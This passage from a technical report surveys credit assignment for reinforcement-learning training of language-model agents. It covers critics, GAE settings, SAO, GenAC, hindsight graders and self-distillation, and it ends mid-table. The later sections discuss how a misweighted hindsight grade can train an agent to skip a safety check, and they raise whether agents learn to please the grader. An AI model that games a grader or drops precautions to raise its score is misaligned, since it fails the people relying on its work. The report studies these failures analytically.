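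Bootstrapping relies on predictions that may be wrong. In the example from the start of this report, the true chances of success before these turns were 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, so three of the four predictions are off by 0.1. With $\lambda = 0$, these errors directly affect the credit. The search gets +0.1 although it didn't change the chance of success, and the decisive click gets 0.4 instead of 0.6. Averaging over more attempts doesn't remove such errors, because the value function repeats them until its predictions improve. If it had predicted 0.7 on the wrong item's page, every wrong click would have received +0.1.

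With $\lambda = 1$, the same errors do much less damage. Subtracting 0.6 instead of 0.5 on the results page lowers the credit of every action there by 0.1, which doesn't change the average update. The wrong click gets +0.4 in the 30% of attempts that succeed after it and −0.6 in the rest, an average of −0.3 instead of −0.2. So a value function used without bootstrapping reduces noise across many attempts, but it can't identify a mistake within a successful attempt.

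Trainers usually apply GAE to tokens instead of turns, which makes training sensitive to small changes in $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward has only 0.6% of its full weight 100 tokens before the end. In an experiment with answers of up to 8,192 tokens, Venkatraman and colleagues noticeably improved the policy's rewards by lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.999888, which leaves the final reward with 40% of its weight at the first token of the longest answers.

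### Why critics fell from use, and two repairs

Most research on language-model training moved away from value functions after *DeepSeekMath* objected to their size and to the difficulty of training them when only the last token receives a reward. DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, made training without a value function popular. But Venkatraman and colleagues point out that the DeepSeek-R1 paper compared only two values of $\lambda$ for long answers, 0.95 and 1. At 0.95, the training signal for early tokens comes almost entirely from the value function's errors, so some of the evidence against value functions came from settings in which they were very unlikely to work.

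*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) describes two fixes from 2025. VC-PPO trains the value function before the policy starts to change. It also sets $\lambda$ separately for the policy's credit and the value function's training target, using $\lambda = 1$ for the target. With a lower $\lambda$, the target contains the value function's own earlier predictions, so the value function can fit the target well and still predict rewards badly.

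Qi and colleagues saw this happen. They measured explained variance, which for a target $G$ is

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}.$$

The metric is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than a constant, and negative for worse ones. It soon approached 1 when measured against a bootstrapped target, but the policy's training remained unstable. Switching the target to the actual reward made training steadier and faster.

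VAPO, the other repair, adapts $\lambda$ to the length $L$ of the response in tokens:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

The final reward then has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at the first token, regardless of length. This weight is about half when $\alpha = 1.5$, the value Hou and colleagues use for agents.

The repair protects the final reward but blurs credit between turns within an attempt. If the shopping agent's four turns are equally long and each prediction changes at the end of its turn, the wrong click gets a credit of +0.28 with $\alpha = 1.5$. In an attempt with 40 equal turns, each turn gets 98% of the credit for what happens on the next. Mistakes in successful attempts will therefore usually still get positive credit, and only averaging over many attempts can give them the correct sign.

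### GLM-5.2 and attempts in pieces

In June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models, and brought back the value function to train it. The model has 744 billion parameters, with 40 billion active for each token, according to Z.ai's repository page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*. Z.ai had trained earlier GLM models with GRPO. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the new model's tasks ran so long that Z.ai split single attempts into pieces, which made group averages awkward to compute.

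One attempt may produce three pieces and another nine, and the sixth piece of the longer one may begin in a situation that no other attempt reached. The group's mean reward is a poor estimate of the chance of success from there, whereas a value function can make a prediction at the start of any piece. Z.ai therefore switched to PPO with a critic. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the next model, GLM-5.3, kept training on single attempts in segments.

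GLM-5.2 scored 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 62.1 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 62.0 and 58.4 for GLM-5.1. The models also differ in other ways, including their attention mechanisms and GLM-5.2's million-token context window, so it is unclear how much the critic contributed to the higher scores. Models can also be trained on very long attempts without a critic, as Wang and colleagues did with the larger Qwen 3.8.

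### Learning from one attempt per task

Single-rollout asynchronous optimization (SAO; Hou et al.) is the method behind GLM-5.2. In asynchronous training, agents keep working on tasks while the trainer updates the policy. GRPO is poorly suited to this because it can't use a group of attempts until the slowest one has finished, and by then the quick ones come from an outdated policy. SAO trains on each attempt as soon as it ends.

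With no group to compare against, everything depends on the value function, and Hou and colleagues take several steps to keep it accurate. They pretrain it on a large set of attempts and then update it twice for every update of the policy. They freeze its attention layers, whose gradients were unstable, and train the rest. They also leave text from the environment out of GAE, so the one-step error at the end of an action compares the prediction there with the prediction at the start of the next action. Finally, the trainer ignores any token whose probability has changed too much since the agent wrote it. This last rule stabilizes GRPO too, so the fairest comparison gives it to both methods:

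| Benchmark | GRPO with token masking | SAO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| BeyondAIME | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| HMMT November 2025 | 84.0 | 88.3 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 27.0 | 29.8 |

The policy, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, could run Python code on the four maths benchmarks. On the fifth benchmark it repaired software, and the difference there was 14 of 500 problems. The two maths runs stayed close for about 400 steps before SAO pulled ahead.

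SAO's gain over GRPO could come from better credit assignment or from training on more tasks per update. Each method used 128 attempts per update, but GRPO made eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, while SAO made one attempt at each of 128.

Another experiment shows that the value function was essential for learning from single attempts. When Hou and colleagues replaced it with the average of the last eight rewards on the same task, scores fell to 79.8% on AIME 2025 and 55.3% on BeyondAIME. Updating the value function only once per policy update gave 95.0% and 69.8%, and training all its layers gave 90.6% and 74.5%.

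Hou and colleagues also tried giving all the tokens in a turn the same credit, which seems natural for an agent. After 400 steps, the better of two versions scored 87.3% on AIME 2025 and 62.8% on BeyondAIME, compared with 89.8% and 66.8% when each token received its own credit. They think separate credit helps because a turn can contain several steps of reasoning.

SAO also adapts when the reward changes. In a simulated writing service, the preferred style switched twice during training, and the policy received one judgment per request. SAO recovered faster than a version that used the average of the last 128 rewards as its baseline, because that average reflected the old preference for a while after each switch.

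### Starting with an untrained critic

The pretrained value function behind SAO isn't public. *Li²SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the method using Qwen3-4B, without a pretrained critic. After ten warm-up steps, the critic's explained variance was about −3 on ordinary maths problems and −5 on problems where the model could call Python over several turns. Its predictions were far worse than a constant prediction, and the policy was already learning from them. On the tool-use problems, explained variance rose above zero around step 36 and reached about 0.4 by step 200.

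Their solution is to start with groups of eight attempts per problem. For the first 60 to 150 steps, the policy learns from GRPO's advantages while the critic learns to predict each attempt's reward minus the group's mean. Without this subtraction, the critic could reduce its error just by learning which problems are easy, without learning to tell a good attempt from a bad one. The trainer switches to single attempts once the critic explains more than 20% of the variance within groups and ranks more than 65% of success-failure pairs correctly, or after 150 steps at the latest.

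The scores below are average accuracies on the AIME competitions of 2024, 2025 and 2026.

| Method | Maths, step 100 | Maths, step 500 | Tool use, step 100 | Tool use, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.1 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 61.8 |
| Single attempts, no pretraining | 25.2 | 61.9 | 45.4 | 63.2 |
| Groups first, then single attempts | 42.5 | 67.0 | 52.2 | 64.6 |

When the value function was not pretrained, the policy trained with it started well behind GRPO. The policy caught up and overtook GRPO only on the tool-use problems. Bai and colleagues argue that a value function adds little to a group comparison when a solution takes a single turn, whereas an attempt with several tool calls mixes good and bad decisions that need separate credit. The results fit this explanation, but a lead of 1.4 points on 90 problems is weak evidence for it.

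The combined method did best throughout. Its 7.4-point lead over GRPO in ordinary maths at step 100 is surprising because the policy had used GRPO's advantages for at least 60 of those steps. The method's token masking may explain part of the lead.

### GenAC: a critic that reasons before it predicts

Shan and colleagues suspect that value functions have a limitation that better settings can't remove. An ordinary value function produces its estimate in a single pass through the network, however hard the question, but judging a half-finished solution may take many steps of reasoning. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a network of fixed depth cannot compute certain value functions in one pass, even if it is very large.

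That result concerns worst cases, so Shan and colleagues also trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of Qwen3-8B-Base from partial solutions, with ten training runs at each size. The large critics were about as inaccurate as the small ones, and results varied widely between runs.

Their alternative, GenAC, writes out its reasoning and then gives a score from 0 to 10, which the trainer converts to a prediction $\hat v$ between 0 and 1. The prompt contains instructions to judge the problem's difficulty, infer the policy's ability from what it has written so far, and look for progress, errors and confusion. It also includes the policy's size and recent success rate, which keeps the critic up to date as the policy improves.

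Training has two stages. The critic first imitates reasoning written by GPT-5, which reduces its squared error from 0.299 to 0.137. It then learns by reinforcement, with a reward of

$$1 - (R - \hat v)^2.$$

A prediction of 0.7 scores 0.91 if the policy succeeds and 0.51 if it fails, and the average score is highest when the prediction equals the true chance of success. This stage reduces the error to 0.051. On the same test, critics that reasoned were more accurate than ordinary critics at every size, and their accuracy improved with size.

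Assigning credit requires telling better steps from worse ones, so Shan and colleagues also tested how often critics picked the best of several possible next steps. With two options, GenAC was right 71% of the time and the ordinary critic 60%. With eight, GenAC was right 33% of the time and the ordinary critic 20%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

The final policies differed less than the critics. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, the policy trained with GenAC scored 51.9%, compared with 50.4% for VC-PPO and 50.2% for GRPO. Nearly all of the gain came from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, where GenAC beat the best alternative by more than three points. Runs with other random seeds also favoured GenAC. Each training step took about 2.1 times as much computation as ordinary PPO. Shan and colleagues have not tested the method on agents.

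### Critics that read the answer or the other attempts

Extra information can make predictions more accurate too, so Venkatraman and colleagues built privileged value functions, which use information hidden from the policy. SDPO also uses hidden information, but it trains the policy to imitate a teacher given that information. Privileged value functions use it only to improve a baseline, so the policy's objective stays the same, provided that the critic gets no information from later in the attempt it is evaluating. All their main experiments use $\lambda = 1$, so any benefit comes from less noise.

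The experiments trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on three kinds of task, and the critic received different privileged information in each. On Reasoning Gym puzzles, the critic received the correct answer. On CodeIO, where the model predicts a program's inputs or outputs, the critic received three other attempts at the same problem with their rewards. On Sudoku, where the policy fills one cell per turn, the critic received the solved grid. The privileged critic led to higher rewards than an ordinary value function on all three, and higher rewards than a group mean wherever one was available.

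The gain was largest on Sudoku. An ordinary value function has to solve much of the puzzle to know whether a half-filled grid can still lead to a solution, while one with the solved grid in its input only has to compare the two grids. Sudoku was also the task most like an agent's work, with many turns and up to 32,768 tokens, and the ordinary value function did worse on it than the group mean. A value function can help more on long tasks, but those tasks can also be harder to evaluate.

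Their other proposal, TETHER, protects training from a bad value function by mixing two baselines:

$$b_t = (1-\rho)\,\bar R_{\text{others}} + \rho\, V(s_t)$$

$\bar R_{\text{others}}$ is the mean reward of the other attempts in the group. In the shopping example, these scored 1, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.33. Before the right click, the value function predicts 0.4. With $\rho = 0.5$, the baseline is 0.37, and the click gets 0.63. After each batch, the trainer finds the $\rho$ whose baseline would have best predicted the rewards and moves $\rho$ towards it for the next batch. Training starts with $\rho = 0$, so the value function gains influence only as its predictions improve.

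TETHER beat the ordinary value function on all three tasks and on MiniF2F, a set of formal proofs with compiler feedback. Compared with the group mean, it did better on Reasoning Gym and MiniF2F, about the same on CodeIO and worse on Sudoku. Oddly, $\rho$ settled at its highest value on Sudoku, so the value function eventually predicted well on the task where relying on it alone had worked worst. Venkatraman and colleagues, who had pretrained the value function for only 20 steps, suspect that bad early predictions set the policy back in ways that later accuracy couldn't fix, which agrees with what Bai and colleagues saw. Their results are rewards during training, from two or three runs per method, not scores on new tasks.

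### Best Practice Critic Optimization

Qi and colleagues looked for the causes of instability by changing one thing at a time. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems it could already solve. A sound training method should reach nearly full reward on these problems, so a failure points to the method rather than the difficulty of the problems.

PPO failed this test because its reward rose and then collapsed. PPO limits the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, so it blocks a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 but permits one from 0.5 to 0.6. Limiting the absolute change instead made training stable with $\lambda = 1$, but not with $\lambda = 0.99$, where the value function's errors affect the credit assigned. Qi and colleagues therefore kept 0.99 while they tested further fixes.

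One problem was that an ordinary output layer can predict impossible rewards. If it predicts 1.4 where the maximum is 1, a success can get a credit of −0.4. They keep predictions between 0 and 1 by passing the raw output $z$ through

$$V = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(z).$$

The common practice of subtracting the batch's average advantage and dividing by the standard deviation also caused problems. Late in training, when nearly every attempt succeeds, the true advantages are close to zero, and the division magnifies the remaining noise. The subtraction can also turn a small positive advantage negative. Without this normalization, the model fitted the training problems equally well and did better on AIME 2025.

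The full method, Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO), combines these repairs with the actual reward as the training target and a length-adaptive $\lambda$. Qi and colleagues compared it with a version of GRPO that made 16 attempts per problem, giving both methods the same total number of attempts. BPCO did better with the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,300 problems and with Qwen3-30B-A3B on another set. The two methods did about equally well with the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

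As with SAO, the critic-based runs covered many more distinct problems per step, which may explain part of their lead over GRPO. It can't explain BPCO's lead over a second baseline, which also used one attempt per problem and included the repairs from VC-PPO and VAPO. That baseline differed from BPCO only in its unbounded predictions and normalized advantages. These two differences had a large effect, since the baseline's AIME accuracy on Qwen3-30B-A3B stopped improving after 100 steps.

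Giving the critic the correct answer improved its predictions and the policy's training reward on the 1,460 problems. Accuracy on AIME 2025 also rose faster, but it peaked earlier and then declined, which Qi and colleagues interpret as overfitting. The run made over a thousand attempts per problem, so a policy that learned faster would also have had more time to overfit. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from any harm specific to giving the critic the answer.

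On the 40,300 problems, showing the critic the answer improved both training and AIME accuracy. Showing it official solutions helped a little, even though only about 7,300 problems had one. In a third test, a language model graded responses to open-ended requests against a rubric. Showing the critic the rubric made its predictions more accurate but did not improve the policy.

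## Whether credit may depend on what happened later

The privileged value functions in the last section could use a reference answer or other attempts at the task, but not the rest of the attempt they were evaluating. This restriction comes from a rule about baselines. A trainer can subtract any baseline from the reward without changing the average update, if the baseline's inputs are independent of the current action, given the history. Much of the dispute over hindsight critics is about how broadly this rule applies.

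Let $s$ be the history before action $a$, and let $z$ be the extra information that the baseline $b(s,z)$ reads. The subtraction changes the average update by the left-hand side of the first line below, which turns out to be zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(s,z)\,\nabla\log\pi(a \mid s) \,\big|\, s\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[b(s,z) \,\big|\, s\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(a \mid s) \,\big|\, s\big]$$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(a \mid s) \,\big|\, s\big] = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \nabla\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

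The first line splits the average of a product into a product of averages, which requires $z$ and $a$ to be independent. The second line holds because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, whatever the policy's weights.

A reference answer passes the test because it existed before the agent acted. Other attempts at the same task and their rewards also pass, because those attempts ran separately. Later turns, the attempt's own reward and any feedback on the finished attempt fail, because the action may have influenced them. GRPO breaks the rule slightly by including an attempt's own reward in the group mean. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that, in a group of $K$ attempts, this only shrinks the credit to $(K-1)/K$ of what it would be if the mean covered only the other attempts. With rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, a success gets 0.5 instead of 0.67, before any division by the standard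 deviation.

A baseline that breaks the rule by using later turns does more damage. After the shopping agent's wrong click, 30% of attempts succeed, so a value function that reads the newly opened page will predict 0.3. Subtracting that prediction gives the click an average credit of 0 instead of −0.2, which removes the effect that training was supposed to measure. In the extreme case, a critic reads the whole attempt, including the reward $R$, and predicts $R$ perfectly. Every turn then gets $R - R = 0$, and the agent learns nothing.

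Bootstrapping also reads the next page but avoids this problem, because it still subtracts the earlier prediction of 0.5.

Independence is sufficient, but not necessary, for a baseline to leave the average update unchanged. Harutyunyan and colleagues construct a baseline that depends on the reward and still has this property. They multiply the reward by $\pi(a \mid s)/h(a \mid s, R)$, the inverse of the hindsight ratio. For the earlier action with a 60% chance of success and a ratio of 1.2, this baseline is 0.83 after a success and 0 after a failure, so it averages 0.5. It also averages 0.5 for every other action in that situation, so subtracting it favours none of them.

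### Separating luck from the action

Credit can safely depend on some facts that emerge later, because the agent didn't cause them. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who plays football badly with strangers and wins because her teammate Megan is very good. With an ordinary baseline of a 50% chance of winning, the victory reinforces everything Alice did, including her mistakes. Megan's skill became apparent only during the game, but Alice's play had no effect on it, so the baseline can include it. That baseline would have predicted a win, leaving almost no credit for Alice.

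Mesnard and colleagues prove that a baseline can use information about later events without biasing the gradient, provided the agent's action didn't influence those events. They also prove that the resulting advantage estimates have no higher variance than those from an ordinary value function. For a language-model agent, such an event might be a server outage halfway through a task. The trainer would have to be sure that the agent hadn't caused the outage, for instance by sending too many requests.

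If a later fact $z$ depends on the action, Mesnard and colleagues can correct for this by multiplying the hindsight prediction by $\pi(a \mid s)/P(a \mid s, z)$. The correction requires that every action is still possible given $z$, which isn't true when $z$ is a full transcript, because the transcript contains the action. Their practical method therefore learns to extract information from the trajectory that affects the reward but doesn't reveal the action.

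In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) estimate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. They draw alternative actions from the policy and have a model edit a real attempt to show the consequences of those actions, while keeping the environment's random events the same. The real attempt and its edited versions form a group, and the baseline for each is the average return of the others. The gradient is unbiased if the edits are exact. Otherwise, its bias is at most proportional to the model's error in predicting returns.

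The variance falls when luck affects the outcome much more than it changes the effects of actions. For a group of four, the proof guarantees an improvement over independent continuations if the standard deviation due to luck alone is at least 3.8 times the standard deviation due to luck changing the effects of actions. A game with randomly appearing obstacles is an example, since jumping doesn't affect which obstacle comes next.

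Kim and colleagues tested the method on the dinosaur game in Google's Chrome browser, where the agent can stand, jump or duck. Over 15 training runs, agents trained with edited attempts hit 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 7.9% for agents trained with futures that the model generated from scratch. The standard deviation across the runs with generated futures was 14.1 points, so a few failed runs probably account for much of the gap. Their other tests used simple choice problems. A language-model agent would need a model that can predict how a website or a customer would have replied to a different message, which may be much harder than editing attempts at the dinosaur game.

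### When a grade changes the goal

Advocates of hindsight critics can reply that the rule is about baselines, which most of their methods don't use. *CriticSearch* adds a grade to the outcome signal, and HCAPO multiplies the reward by a weight. Using the outcome is not a mistake in itself, since the ordinary reward already depends on everything that happened later. Jiang and colleagues show that when the reward is 1 or 0, the ordinary policy gradient can be rewritten exactly as a comparison between what the agent does in successful attempts and what it does in general. An added or reweighted signal should instead be judged by whether it changes which policy scores best.

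Potential-based shaping, a 1999 result that Zhu and colleagues cite, adds reward without changing the agent's goal. The reward added at each turn is the change in a score given to the situation. Over an attempt these changes cancel, leaving only the last score minus the first. If all attempts end on the same score, the agent can't increase the total added reward by acting differently. Grades given separately to each turn don't cancel this way, so they can change the goal.

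The following illustration uses invented numbers. A coding agent can check its work before submitting it or skip the check. One task in five contains a hidden fault, which the check always finds and the agent then repairs. Checking therefore always succeeds, while skipping succeeds 80% of the time. A hindsight grader marks the check Good only when it found a fault, and marks skipping Good whenever the attempt succeeded. The average grade is 0.2 for checking and 0.8 for skipping. If the trainer gives the grade a weight of $w$ and the raw reward a weight of $1-w$, the average scores are

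$$\text{check: } (1-w)\times 1 + w \times 0.2 = 1 - 0.8w, \qquad \text{skip: } (1-w)\times 0.8 + w\times 0.8 = 0.8.$$

They are equal at $w = 0.25$. Above that, training favours skipping, and an agent that learns to always skip will fail a fifth of its tasks. The threshold depends on how a system scales its signals. For example, it is 1/3 if the trainer adds the grade to the full reward.

The critic gives skipping a check full credit for successes that checking would also have achieved. Each grade is easy to defend on its own, because most checks found nothing and most attempts without one succeeded. More samples won't fix the error, because the average grades wrongly favor skipping.

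The same hindsight gives the right answer when it is used in a counterfactual baseline. The baseline may take into account whether a task contains a fault, because the agent's decision to check doesn't affect whether the fault is there. If the agent checks half the time, its chance of success is 1 without a fault and 0.5 with one.

| Task | Share | Grade, check | Grade, skip | Reward minus baseline, check | Reward minus baseline, skip |
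|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 80% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fault | 20% | 1 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average | | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

The last two averages are the true advantages, since the agent succeeds 90% of the time overall. Tasks without a fault contribute nothing, because the agent would have succeeded with either choice.

Deletion tests are open to the same error as the grader. Four out of five attempts would still succeed without the check, so it looks redundant in those attempts. Wen and colleagues' rule of keeping every step that only gathers information looked like a limitation earlier, but here it would keep the check.

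Some evidence suggests that language models misjudge sound decisions in a similar way. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 models records of a task with two tools, one clearly more reliable than the other over at least 180 runs each. After a scripted run in which the better tool failed by chance, the model wrote a lesson. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson and the full record and chose a tool. It chose the less reliable one in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

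The effect was much smaller when the record stated that failures were independent, and only six of the 11 models clearly showed it. Telling the writer to judge the decision by what was known beforehand reduced the 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instruction for successes and failures, and allowing the writer to recommend no change, reduced it to 3.1%. When the worse tool succeeded by luck, there was almost no corresponding effect. The writer was producing lessons for an agent's memory rather than grades for training, but a grader that reads the outcome has to make the same kind of judgment.

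### When the hindsight ratio is right

The exact hindsight ratio credits the precaution correctly. If the agent checks half the time, 56% of its successful attempts include the check, so the ratio is 1.11 for checking and 0.89 for skipping. The ratio is conditioned only on success, so a check that found nothing gets the same ratio as one that found a fault.

Harutyunyan and colleagues' formulas give correct estimates under two conditions. The hindsight probabilities have to be exact for the current policy, so the trainer has to update them as the policy learns. The trainer also has to average over the right set of attempts, which is different for each of the two formulas.

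HCAPO and RELACE use prompted and clipped scores, and meet neither condition. Chakrabarti and Indurthi note that RELACE changes only the advantage estimates and not the environment's reward, but this offers little protection because the policy learns from the advantages. Tan and colleagues rely on the GRPO term in HCAPO to keep training directed at success. In the precaution example, an outcome term does this only if the weight on the hindsight signal is low enough.

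GraphHCA is exact under its assumptions, one of which is that an action always leads to the same next state. When an action can lead to different states, GraphHCA's use of logarithms can give more credit to the worse action. This matters for agents that deal with websites and human users, which are often unpredictable. Suppose one action leads to a state with a 50% chance of success, while another leads to certain success 60% of the time and certain failure otherwise. The second action is better because it succeeds more often. But ignoring discounting, and with GraphHCA's minimum probability of 0.01, the average logarithm is −0.69 for the first action and −1.84 for the second, so the first gets more step credit.

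### Why self-distillation changes the optimum

Self-distillation replaces the goal more openly, because it trains the policy to match a teacher instead of to earn reward. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, work out what this does to the best possible policy. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the initial policy $\pi_0$, the optimum of ordinary reinforcement learning is

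$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

If the teacher is $\pi_0$ with a correct answer $c$ in its prompt, the optimum of self-distillation is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{1+\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid c)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]\right).$$

The second formula has no reward term. Correctness matters only in choosing the examples, and an answer becomes more probable by resembling them. Suppose two correct answers start with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps their ratio at 4 to 1 because they earn the same reward. If most examples look like the more probable answer, the teacher might give the two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.05. With $\beta = 1$, self-distillation then raises the ratio to 6.9 to 1.

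Nicolicioiu and colleagues found the same narrowing when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs with several valid routes. The self-distilled model did well with one try per problem, but rarely solved more problems when given further tries. On a test set with fewer valid routes, it solved nothing. Their derivation covers teachers that read correct answers, as in one version of SDPO, but not teachers that read only an error message or a written correction.

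A teacher that earns more reward than the student can still make the student worse. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove this in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, using an example with three actions. The numbers below are invented to match their description. The last column shows the student's probabilities after one idealized step of SDPO's loss, which multiplies each probability by the teacher-to-student ratio raised to the power 0.1, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

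| Action | Reward | Student | Teacher | Student after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.075 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.725 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.200 |
| Average reward | | 0.45 | 0.525 | 0.438 |

The teacher avoids the mediocre action, so the step moves probability away from it, mostly to the bad action. With a fixed teacher, the student would eventually reach 0.525. In self-distillation, the teacher usually changes along with the student, so the student is not guaranteed to reach that value.

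Agrawal and colleagues also show that correcting each token separately can lead to a worse final policy, because the correction to an early choice ignores the disagreements between teacher and student that the choice leads to later. In their two-step example, separate corrections converge to an average reward of 1/3, while the full gradient reaches 2/5. Their method, DistIL, takes later disagreement into account when correcting earlier choices. It also uses a different loss, and they prove that moving towards a better teacher under this loss increases reward, given standard assumptions about step size.

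Another problem arises when the teacher acts on facts the student can't see. Suppose two kettles look the same on the results page, but the teacher is given the right catalogue number and opens the correct one immediately. The student can at best copy the teacher's average behaviour, which is to open each kettle half the time. It won't learn to compare the specifications first, because the teacher never needs to. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) shows that the mismatch that training can't remove equals the amount of information the teacher's choice reveals about the hidden fact, which is one bit in this example.

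Robotics researchers call this problem the imitation gap. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, describes experiments in which giving the teacher privileged information lowered reasoning models' scores by up to 17% in relative terms. According to the review, such information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution.

A value function that takes the catalogue number as input avoids the gap, because the policy never imitates the value function. But Venkatraman and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike self-distillation, this approach can't use a critique of the finished attempt.

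### What a log can reveal about an action

Credit in any form should reflect the effect the action had. Zhang's survey gives two results on when the evidence can show that effect.

The first concerns experiments in which the trainer restores the exact state before an action, runs the action in one branch and a reference action in the other, and continues both under the same policy and scoring rule. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of the action's effect relative to that reference. A different reference action or later policy would define a different effect. Restoring the state includes restoring the environment, since giving the model the same text again doesn't undo a change to a database.

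An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. In the shopping example, the wrong click lowers the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.3, a difference of 0.2. The standard error of that difference is 0.15 with 20 restarts per branch, nearly as large as the effect, and 0.07 with 100.

The second result is that a text log may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a server runs old or new software with equal probability, and the log doesn't record which. The agent always uses tool A with the old software and tool B with the new, and it always succeeds. If A works with both versions and B only with the new one, A is better by 50 percentage points. If B works with both and A only with the old one, A is worse by 50 points. The logs are identical in both cases, so no critic could determine which case is true from the logs alone, however many it read.

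The example depends on the agent reacting to something missing from the log. If the log contains everything the agent read, the agent's choice between A and B is random given that text. Comparing many attempts that share the same text then reveals the choice's average effect, which is why policy gradients work without restoring anything. But long attempts rarely share the same text after the first few turns, and some critics read only a shortened record. Zhang's survey examined the papers for 42 methods in full, and 10 of those methods explicitly address information that may be missing from the history.

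Zhang therefore treats critics' grades, language-model judges' scores and probability ratios as proxies for an action's effect, unless someone has calibrated them against suitable experiments. Training on these proxies may still produce better agents. To test a critic, a researcher can restore the state at a sample of turns, measure the actions' effects directly, and compare them with the critic's grades.

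## How accurate hindsight grades are, and whether agents learn to please the grader

A grade can be accurate in three senses. It can match a person's judgment of the turn. It can match the turn's measured effect, which is how much more often the agent succeeds when it continues from just after the turn than from just before it. Or it can produce a better agent when used in training. A grade can be accurate in one sense and not in another. Most people would call the shopping agent's opening search good, but its measured effect is zero because the chance of success stays at 0.5. A grader that marks every such search Good agrees with people, but its grades don't help the agent learn which search to choose.

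### Agreement with people

*CriticSearch*, whose critic labels each search Good or Bad, compares automatic grades with human judgments. Twelve people judged the searches in 20 trajectories from an existing 7-billion-parameter search agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen2.5-7B graded the same searches. Two other methods scored them without a grader model. One gave every search the outcome reward of its trajectory, and the other had the agent continue ten times from each search and averaged the results.

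Gemini agreed with people about 80% of the time, more than any other method. Qwen3-30B-A3B also agreed with them more often than the repeated continuations did, while Qwen2.5-7B agreed about as often as the continuations. The outcome reward agreed with them least. When the critic couldn't see the reference answer, it agreed with people moderately less often, but still more often than the outcome reward did.

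The continuations may have done badly because their score was the success rate after a search, not the change in that rate caused by the search. A pointless repeat search on an easy question therefore scores high, though people would mark it Bad. Estimating the rate from ten continuations also leaves a standard error of up to 0.16. The test uses the human labels as the ground truth, so it can't show whether people judge a search's effect better than continuations do.

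The sample is also very small. If these attempts had the same limit of four searches as the training runs, the test covers at most 80 searches. An agreement of 80% could then reflect a true rate from about 70% to 87%, and the real uncertainty is larger because searches in the same attempt resemble each other. Without knowing how often the 12 people agreed with one another, we also can't easily tell how close 80% is to the highest agreement we could expect.

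*Critic Experience Bank* labels steps on web and phone tasks in two ways. A strict rule accepts only actions that match a reference solution, while GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, also accepts harmless exploration and other valid routes. The two sets of labels agree on 74% to 82% of steps, so a grader could disagree with a label about one time in five just because it applies a different but reasonable standard.

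### Finding the decisive error

In another test, a model must find the step that caused a run to fail. Most of this research starts from Who&When (2025), a benchmark of logs from failed runs by teams of language-model agents. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a decisive error as a step whose correction would have made the run succeed. If there are several, the earliest is the right answer. This definition depends on the measured effect of correcting a step, but the benchmark's labels record annotators' judgments of that effect.

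The original benchmark prompted models in three ways: to read the whole log at once, to inspect one step at a time, or to repeatedly narrow the search to part of the log. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) calls the resulting accuracy "miserable", even for the leading models of the time.

Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on the benchmark's short logs (nine steps on average) and long logs (29 on average). The table gives the percentage of logs for which each model named the right step and, for the long logs, the right agent.

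| Model | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs | Right agent, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.7 | 0.0 | 46.4 |
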